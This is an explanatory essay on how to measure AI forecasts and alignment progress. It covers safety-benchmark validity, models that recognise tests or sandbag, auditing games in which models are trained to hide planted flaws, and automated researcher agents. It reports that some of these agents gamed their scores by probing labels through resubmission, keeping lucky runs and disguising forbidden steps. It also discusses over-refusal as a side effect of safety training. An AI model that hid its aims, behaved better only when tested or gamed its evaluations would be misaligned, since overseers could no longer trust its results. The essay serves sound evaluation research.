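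Nobody knows s exactly, but an organiser can ask forecasters what they would believe from public evidence alone and what else changed their minds. Forecasters should also say whose opinions they have adopted. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's views, so averaging his forecast with theirs would count their opinions more than once. Since AI forecasters rely heavily on the same charts from METR and Epoch AI, a simple average or median will often be closer to the right answer than a formula that assumes independence.

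Averaging the dates from different methods can give a date that none of them supports, such as 2030 when one method points to 2027 and another to 2033. The AI Futures Project combines the full range of dates from each method, weighted by how much its members trust that method. This preserves a substantial chance of both early and late arrival, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for both.

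### Naming the evidence in advance

Forecasters, like funders, should choose their evidence before they see the results. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters listed observations that would change the forecast. Time horizons growing clearly faster than exponentially would point to much earlier dates. A solid trend from coding uplift studies would be better evidence than METR's trend, and AI coding revenue would also matter if it seemed likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers.

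Such a list is more useful with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028. If it does, she puts the chance that AI will complete a multi-week software project without help by mid-2027 at 80%. If it does not, she puts that chance at 30%. Her forecast should then rise to 64% if AI completes such a project by mid-2027 and fall to 16% if it does not. If she is unwilling to go as low as 16%, she should change one of her probabilities before the result is known.

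She also has to decide in advance what will count as an observation. If her forecast depended on GPT-5.6 Sol passing a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, the model would have failed under METR's standard rule and passed under the other two. She could commit to the standard rule, or to ignoring any result whose interval includes 24 hours. If she chose the second option, this test would not have changed her forecast.

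The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that companies will develop AI as fast as the technology allows. If the milestone has not arrived by 2029, the project's forecasters could blame a new law or a voluntary pause. To keep the forecast testable, they would have to state now how much delay each kind of slowdown would excuse.

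## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

It is harder to tell whether AI systems are becoming safer than whether an Automated Coder exists, because researchers do not agree on what to look for. A forecaster can say in advance what would count as an Automated Coder and check for one later. Alignment research is usually defined as research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but this covers only part of what people mean by "alignment".

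*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three aims that are all called safety. *Task reliability* means that a system does what people ask of it. *Social judiciousness* means that its use does not create or worsen harmful trends, such as discrimination. *Takeover avoidance* means that a highly capable future system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests.

Progress towards one aim can set back another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks does what its designers want, but it may polarise its users. If developers train a model never to write objectionable reasoning, its reasoning will look better, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions. Reducing *hallucinations*, which are facts that a model makes up, limits the spread of misinformation. But a model that understands the world and its own situation better could also deceive its overseers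 more effectively if it had a reason to.

Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as removing harmful material from training data, serves several aims. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave measuring how often the aims conflict to later research. Still, an average over "alignment benchmarks" could rise while one of the three aims suffered, so an evaluator should name the aim before choosing a benchmark.

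### Separating safety from capability

More capable AI systems do better on most tests, whatever the tests are for. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far this explains the scores on safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put the benchmarks on one scale.
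2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score.
3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
4. They calculated the correlation between the models' ranks on capability and on safety.

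Ren and colleagues also analysed 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and found broadly similar results. For comparison, two of the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. They regarded correlations below 0.40 as low.

| What the safety benchmark covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
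| Knowledge of ethics | 0.82 |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Questions used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Older tests with deliberately misleading text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | −0.43 to −0.28 |
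| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. These figures are now out of date, since the models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which developers have long since surpassed. The method is still useful, and so is one result, which shows exactly how capability can affect a safety score.

A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states a confidence of c and is right a share a of the time, its expected score is

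(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 99% confident but right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.098 (lower is better). Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the correlation fell to 0.20 when Ren and colleagues used a measure based on the first term alone.

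### What the correlations can show

Suppose a safety score S depends on capability C and on a separate safety property U, which are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1:

S = 0.9C + 0.44U

A new safety technique that raises U by half a standard deviation adds 0.22 to the score. A company can get the same increase by making its model more capable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which it was probably going to do anyway. If the company does both, nobody can tell from the score how much the technique contributed.

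Researchers can avoid this by comparing one model's scores before and after applying the technique, provided its capability stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep following such rules. They report that some early work on robustness used metrics that controlled for capability, but that later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as the better calibration measure does.

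A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because capability can itself make a system safer. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants needs to know how often each recommends a dangerous dose, but not why one does so less often. A funder who wants to know whether safety research is working also needs to know whether the better assistant is safer because of that research or because it knows more medicine. High correlations therefore cast more doubt on claims about what caused progress than on claims about how safe a system is.

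This defence of capability gains has limits. The models that knew more medicine also knew more about weapons, so accidents could fall while malicious users became able to do more harm. The defence is strongest for task reliability and weakest for takeover avoidance, because the danger of takeover comes from capability.

A low correlation is even less informative. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero with capability. Two real effects can also cancel out, for instance if stronger models recognise more harmful requests but are better at carrying out the ones they accept. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the benchmarks that had seemed unrelated to capability. Many had very low correlations with one another, so they may measure different parts of safety, or some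 may measure nothing useful.

Only the three jailbreak tests agreed clearly with each other. Some of that agreement may be because all three used the same collection of harmful requests.

### Later tests of the same question

*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. It measured capability by ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same website, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment. Voters reward both competence and good behaviour, so either use is defensible, but the choice can change a study's conclusion.

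How closely a safety benchmark's scores correlate with general knowledge can depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. For the same answers, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score was the average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when it was the share of safe records that the model labelled correctly.

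R-Judge's official score, called F1, has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Suppose a program labels everything unsafe without reading it. If a share π of the records really are unsafe, the program's score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell the records apart.

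Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of 18 models on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It came last at recognising R-Judge's safe records and was among the worst at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in its data. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. A developer who chose a model by AgentHarm alone could end up with one that is easy to hijack.

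Small samples can make such patterns look more systematic than they are. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising safe records with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is larger but still too small to rely on the exact figures in the table above.

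AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test did agree. Their correlation was 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both test whether a model will help with something harmful, so benchmarks may work reasonably well for one narrow behaviour even if no score can measure overall safety.

### Reviews of construct validity

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problems on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group agreed with one another and whether they agreed less with benchmarks in other groups, which is a test of discriminant validity.

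Capability benchmarks correlated with others in their group, but reasoning tests correlated just as strongly with knowledge tests as with each other. Safety benchmarks in the same group often did not correlate. Correlations between two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, were frequently close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with others in their own group. The main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so Ren and colleagues' general finding is less likely to be a peculiarity of older models.

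BBQ, the best-known bias benchmark, shows how this happens. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

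The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade answers tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things. After Desai and colleagues adjusted for this, two benchmarks for the same concept were no more alike than two for different concepts. If a company reports good results on five safety benchmarks with AI graders, some of the agreement between those results may come from the graders.

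Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias can take many forms, and a model may avoid one while showing another. As expected, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is why researchers had created separate tests for excessive refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on tests of harmful requests and fail tests of excessive refusal, so developers should report both.

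Weak agreement is less surprising given how researchers build benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed articles on 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

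### Models that recognise tests

All these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It may notice that a company is fictional, or that a temptation appears too conveniently. If the model then behaves better than usual, the test will make it look safer than it is. Jha and colleagues mention a related worry, that models that better understand their situation may be more able to *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than they can. A model that sandbagged in a test of dangerous skills would also look safer than it is.

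If developers reward good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations, even without a hostile plan.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a share q of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The test will then show a misbehaviour rate of p(1 − q). Here is an invented comparison of two models:

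| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real use | 10% | 20% |
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 8% | 2% |

The test result improves fourfold while real behaviour gets twice as bad. The value of q may well rise as models become more capable, so this bias could grow from one model to the next.

Adding more tests offers little protection against misleading results. If the newer model recognises 90% of the tests for deception, it will probably recognise most of the tests for sabotage and blackmail too, and all three results will make the model look safer than it is for the same reason.

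The bias can also make a model look less safe, because a model that spots a fictional scenario might play the villain. In one such scenario, Wang and colleagues gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Either figure could partly reflect how the model understood the story. Among the first 21 models tested, the more knowledgeable ones behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. The correlation was −0.16 across a larger group of 40, though the difference between the two correlations could be chance. If the more knowledgeable models had mostly been recognising the test and behaving well, the correlation should have been positive. This is mild evidence against a large bias of that kind in these models, but little evidence about later ones.

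Evaluators can check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test by giving it two versions, one more realistic, and comparing the results. They can also read the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. Suppose the model mentions a test in 300 of 1,000 runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the other 700, or 4.5% overall. The rate in real use is probably closer to 6%. Even that figure will be too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing it down. The best check is behaviour in real use, but serious misbehaviour there may be rare, and people may not notice it.

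### Whether misalignment can be measured at all

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that for complex goals the difficulty goes deeper than faulty tests. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure how far an AI system's objective is from the true objective, someone must first state the true objective precisely.
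2. For socially or ethically complex tasks, nobody can do this, which is why developers use proxies.
3. If there were a reliable measure of the gap, developers could use it to build a better proxy, but there is none.
4. Measuring degrees of misalignment is therefore impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives.

LaCroix makes an exception for simple, well-specified tasks, and treats alignment as a matter of degree that also depends on whose interests count.

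The first premise is too strong. The doctors who ran the heart-drug trial had no complete definition of health, but they could still detect the harm by counting deaths. LaCroix's own main example is similar: some police forces use software to predict crime from arrest records, which show where the police have been more than where crime occurs. A survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime could reveal much of that gap without a formula for good policing.

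Developers use imperfect measures to improve their proxies, and the improved proxies have smaller or different gaps. The third premise overlooks this because it treats a measure as either reliable or useless. The argument does show that developers cannot guarantee that their proxies capture everything important.

Some partial measurements are still possible. If a new model does better than the old one on every quality that a group of users cares about, it is better for that group however they weight those qualities. Evaluators can also establish a lower bound on misalignment by counting the failures they find, and they can plant failures to test how many they miss. They cannot establish an upper bound in the same way, because a model that passes every test may have flaws that no test covers.

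LaCroix wants developers and regulators to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. That question makes sense only if evidence can show that one system is more aligned than another. A developer might have good evidence that a new model deceives customers less often than the old one when it handles refunds, but no test could support the claim that the model is 95% aligned.

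## Tests with known answers as a measure of alignment research

When evaluators plant a flaw in an AI model, they know what a good test of that model should find. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. In an *auditing game*, one group builds a model organism, and auditors who do not know the flaw try to find it. If they succeed more often with a new tool than without it, the tool probably helps auditors find flaws, at least flaws of that kind.

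*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's flaw, a hidden aim of exploiting the way developers reward models in training. In another game, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start the same game afresh hundreds of times.

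### A proposed measure of progress

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argues that repeatable games could give alignment auditing an agreed number to improve, as other areas of machine learning have. People who design model architectures, for example, try to predict text more accurately with the same computing power. Alignment researchers have no such number, so newcomers do not know what to work on, and the field relies on a few senior people who disagree with one another.

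Marks proposes that auditing researchers should build tools that raise an AI agent's success rate across a standard set of model organisms, or *testbeds*. If the agent finds the flaw in 40% of games without a tool and 55% with it, the tool raises its success rate by 15 percentage points. Some researchers, for instance, develop methods for comparing a model before and after training and judge them by whether the results look right. Marks would have them give each method to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned in other ways, or finds similar flaws.

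Marks claims only that the measure has "the right shape". In 2025 there was only one good testbed for open-ended audits, so his team had to develop and test its agent on the same model. A planted flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone suspects it, so a researcher who knows the answer can accidentally give it away in the agent's instructions. Testbeds will also have to change as AI does. Marks would find it "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws, because researchers might then develop tools that work on nothing else.

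### Whether a bad measure is worse than none

In a comment on Marks's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the proposal would take the field in the wrong direction:

1. Major scientific advances introduce new concepts and change which questions are worth asking.
2. Nobody can therefore say in advance which measure a major advance will improve.
3. A bad measure is worse than none, because it draws people into the wrong work.
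4. Researchers, especially new ones, should therefore try to understand misalignment, not to raise a number that somebody else chose.

Ngo argued that if physicists had settled on a number to improve after Galileo, they would not have made most of their later progress, since they could not have known which numbers mattered. He also blamed the pursuit of scores in machine learning for people's poor understanding of how AI systems think.

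Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but replied that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not the solution comes with a number. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did in 1945 when they produced a far larger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought possible. If auditing success was a bad measure, he wanted to hear its specific flaws.

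Ngo's examples show that a measure cannot rank ideas nobody has had yet, but they leave open whether it can compare two existing tools, as a company must do if it has to audit a new model next month. His argument is stronger for a funder planning ten years ahead, because a project that changes how people think about misalignment might not raise any agent's success rate for years. Such a funder would be wise to keep part of its budget for work that the measure does not capture.

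Another commenter raised the kind of objection Marks had asked for. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so auditors can often uncover those aims just by questioning the models in many different ways. The commenter did not expect this to work on the AI systems that would be most dangerous. Researchers could therefore raise their success rate on today's testbeds with tools that would fail on those systems.

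### Results from 56 flawed models

AuditBench, which Marks helped to build, supplies many more testbeds. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which have 14 flaws between them. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each flaw in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training them on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess to their flaws. The method that also penalised confessions directly worked better.

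The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and an AI grader counted the game as a success if any guess matched the planted flaw. The agent played 16 games against each model with each tool:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
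| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, three of the tools were useless on average, partly because the agent neglected them. For example, the agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the games where it was available. The success rate therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it, and a better agent might make a different tool look best. The changes meant to make models honest did harm because they often made models admit to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

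The top score of 58% also depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the flaws. With text continuation and a helper, the agent succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because these models can reproduce those documents when they continue a text. The four groups are equal in size, so the agent's average on the two groups trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. On the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

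These results support the worry that testbeds may not resemble the cases that matter, since the tools helped least with the models that were hardest to audit. But they also support Marks's approach, because this weakness would have gone unnoticed without varied testbeds. If AuditBench had included only models trained on documents, auditing would have looked close to solved.

An average can also undervalue a tool that finds flaws that other tools often miss. The summaries in the table come from Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. With the summaries, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 games that a model gives in to mistaken users, up from 17 without them. It discovered in only 37 of 64 that a model withholds information to protect animals, down from 60. If games were independent, one audit with Petri and one without would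 together find the first flaw 74% of the time and the second 97%. Two audits without Petri would find them 46% and over 99% of the time. A company should therefore keep Petri, even though it lowers the average.

Even an auditor with the best average success rate leaves a lot of doubt about a model that passes. Suppose 20% of new models have a hidden flaw, and the auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 9.5%. At a 22% success rate, the average across tools on the hardest group, it falls only to 16%.

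### Performance gap recovered

Another line of research asks how people could train an AI system that is more capable than they are, when the system might learn their mistakes. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task with only that help. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) shows how well it does:

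PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's own score, "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and "achieved" is its score after training with the weak model's help. If the weak model scores 60, the strong model achieves 72 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

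PGR magnifies noise when the gap is small. An error of one point in the achieved score changes PGR by 0.05 if the scores at the two ends are 60 and 80, but by 0.25 if they are 60 and 64. Researchers should therefore publish all three scores along with the ratio.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this research themselves. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example with scores of 60 and 80, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of 64.6, and 0.97 to a score of 79.4.

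The comparison favoured the agents, which had more working hours and could invent methods as well as tune them. They could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents search for answers that scored well on the test data, so some of the 0.97 may come from selecting answers that did well by chance.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them:

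- On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it needed no supervisor.
- On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next model from it.
- Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

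The last trick has a small effect if an agent uses it sparingly. The agents applied it to the five answers they were least sure of. In a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap, five corrected answers would add at most 0.025 to PGR. But an agent with unlimited submissions could repeat the trick until it knew every label. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

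The researchers used the preference task for the main result because it was harder to exploit, then tried two of the agents' methods on the other tasks. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming. As a third test, they used a method with a PGR of 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 on the company's own systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

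Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences. A single failed attempt also does not show that the agents' other methods would fail. For now, the results show that agents can raise PGR quickly on small models, but they give little reason to think that Anthropic's large models have become easier to supervise.

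### Agents that repair known flaws

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems and included more safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

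closed share = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed 25% of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean to combine three to five benchmarks for each fault, so a method scored 0 on a fault if any one of those benchmarks did not improve.

The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the Petri audits. These results are better evidence of improvement than the agents' own scores, although the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models and may have missed the same things.

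For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. With four ideas, roughly the number people submitted per fault, it would be only 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct contest.

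Two experiments show what happens with fewer safeguards. In one, a team of agents tried to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions, but had only one benchmark to work on. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on a different benchmark, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they had not seen.

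Several benchmarks together worked much better, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on four deception methods from different places in the agents' ranking. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and higher is worse:

| Deception method | Petri score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 |
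| Winner | 5.7 |

The method near the bottom had a positive score on the benchmarks, yet it left the model more deceptive than before. Between the middle and the top, the benchmark score kept rising but the audits showed no further improvement. On hidden instructions, the top method was slightly better than the middle one, 2.1 against 2.5. The lack of further improvement in the audits may be an early sign of overoptimisation, or small models may have a limit to how honest they can become, but four methods are too few to tell.

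In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. However, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and used Petri to choose between them, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

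Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Others had copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden step. The figure covers only cheating that another Claude model noticed, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

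*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, says that an "objective benchmark" decides whether a repair works. But people had to choose the benchmarks before the agents started work, and they checked each one by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. Mistakes in these human judgements affect every later score.

### Catching a false gain

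When one of these scores rises, the cause may be better research, or it may be luck, a shortcut or a side effect. A different check can reveal each kind of false gain:

| Possible false gain | Check | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The winner was lucky | Score it once on new data | The gain shrinks |
| The method fits one benchmark | Use a benchmark from another source | The gain disappears |
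| The tool detects how researchers planted the flaw | Have other people plant new flaws by other means | Success falls |
| The tool works only on planted flaws | Use flaws that arose in ordinary training | The tool misses them |
| Training damaged the model | Test harmless requests and general skills | The model refuses or does worse |
| The auditor suspects every model | Include models with no planted flaw | It reports flaws in them too |

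An evaluator needs more held-out flaws than it might seem. If a tool finds all of n flaws that its makers had never seen, the share of similar flaws it misses could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26% for ten flaws and 6% for fifty. Evaluators should count different flaws rather than models, so AuditBench's 56 models count as 14 flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on models with six of those flaws, which leaves eight for a fair test.

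Held-out tests also stop being independent once researchers use them to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they needed Petri as a fresh test of the one they chose. An evaluator should therefore plan for three sets of tests: one for improving methods, one for choosing between them, and one to use only at the end.

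Checks for side effects can reverse a result. When agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. Without the check, the agents would have chosen models that were useless for ordinary requests. For larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that produced incoherent text, which a judge would rate as harmless, or that made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested.

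Such checks have to be sensitive enough to detect the damage. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if it clearly reduced a model's general skills, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points would pass. All ten winning methods lowered models' scores for following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but no single drop was large enough to disqualify a method. If the methods had done no harm and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would have fallen only about one time in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, since every test used the same 200 prompts, but the pattern suggests real harm that was too small to detect in each method separately.

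AuditBench contains no sound models, and it counts a correct guess even if the agent's other nine are wrong, so its scores do not measure how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model. Suppose one tool finds 58% of flaws but also reports a serious flaw in half of all sound models, while another finds 36% and reports a serious flaw in 10% of sound models. The first tool would rank higher by success rate, even though its reports are barely evidence of a flaw, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 compared with 3.6 for the second.

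Naturally occurring flaws are the best check on whether results from model organisms carry over to real models. Marks suggests using models whose problems people discovered after release, such as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the company withdrew because it flattered users. But that case may be in an auditing agent's training data, so finding the flaw would prove little. Companies could avoid this by saving each audit report before a model's release and later comparing it with the problems users found.

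Researchers know exactly which flaws they planted in a model, though planted flaws can be artificial. Flaws that users report are real, but the list is incomplete and leaves out any that are well hidden. Because these weaknesses differ, a tool that does well on both kinds of flaw has passed a much stricter test than one that does well on twice as many planted flaws.

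## Judging a whole body of alignment research

A company deciding whether to release a new AI model has to combine its audits, benchmark scores and experiments into one judgement. This *overall safety assessment* is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the model is to be safe. It can be a long risk report or one person's opinion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such an assessment could be disastrously wrong even if nobody had sabotaged the research and every study in it was sound. They count a model as safe if it is not *scheming*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

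Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers cannot safely observe the outcome that matters most, which is whether a highly capable model would do serious harm if it had the chance.
2. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and model organisms, and have to judge how much each result reveals about the real model.
3. The errors in these judgements are correlated, because the studies share methods and assumptions.
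4. An assessment that treats the results as independent will be overconfident.
5. If AI agents do the research, the errors will probably be harder to find.

### The outcome nobody can safely observe

In the heart-drug trial, doctors could count deaths and stop the treatment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment researchers may have nothing similar. More direct feedback is usually less safe to collect. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can start it on a virtual trading account, then give it a real one, and finally let it try to raise the value of a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, but the developer can survive a failure at any of them. With alignment, the most direct test would be to release a dangerous system and see what happens. The safest option would be to reward research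 that looks good to human readers, which is a poor proxy for research that works.

Without the outcome, the accuracy of a company's assessments is also hard to check. Suppose a company puts the risk from each of ten models at 1%. The chance that all ten will be safe is 90% if the company is right, and still 35% if the real risk is 10% each. Ten safe releases therefore favour the company's figure over 10% by a likelihood ratio of only 2.6.

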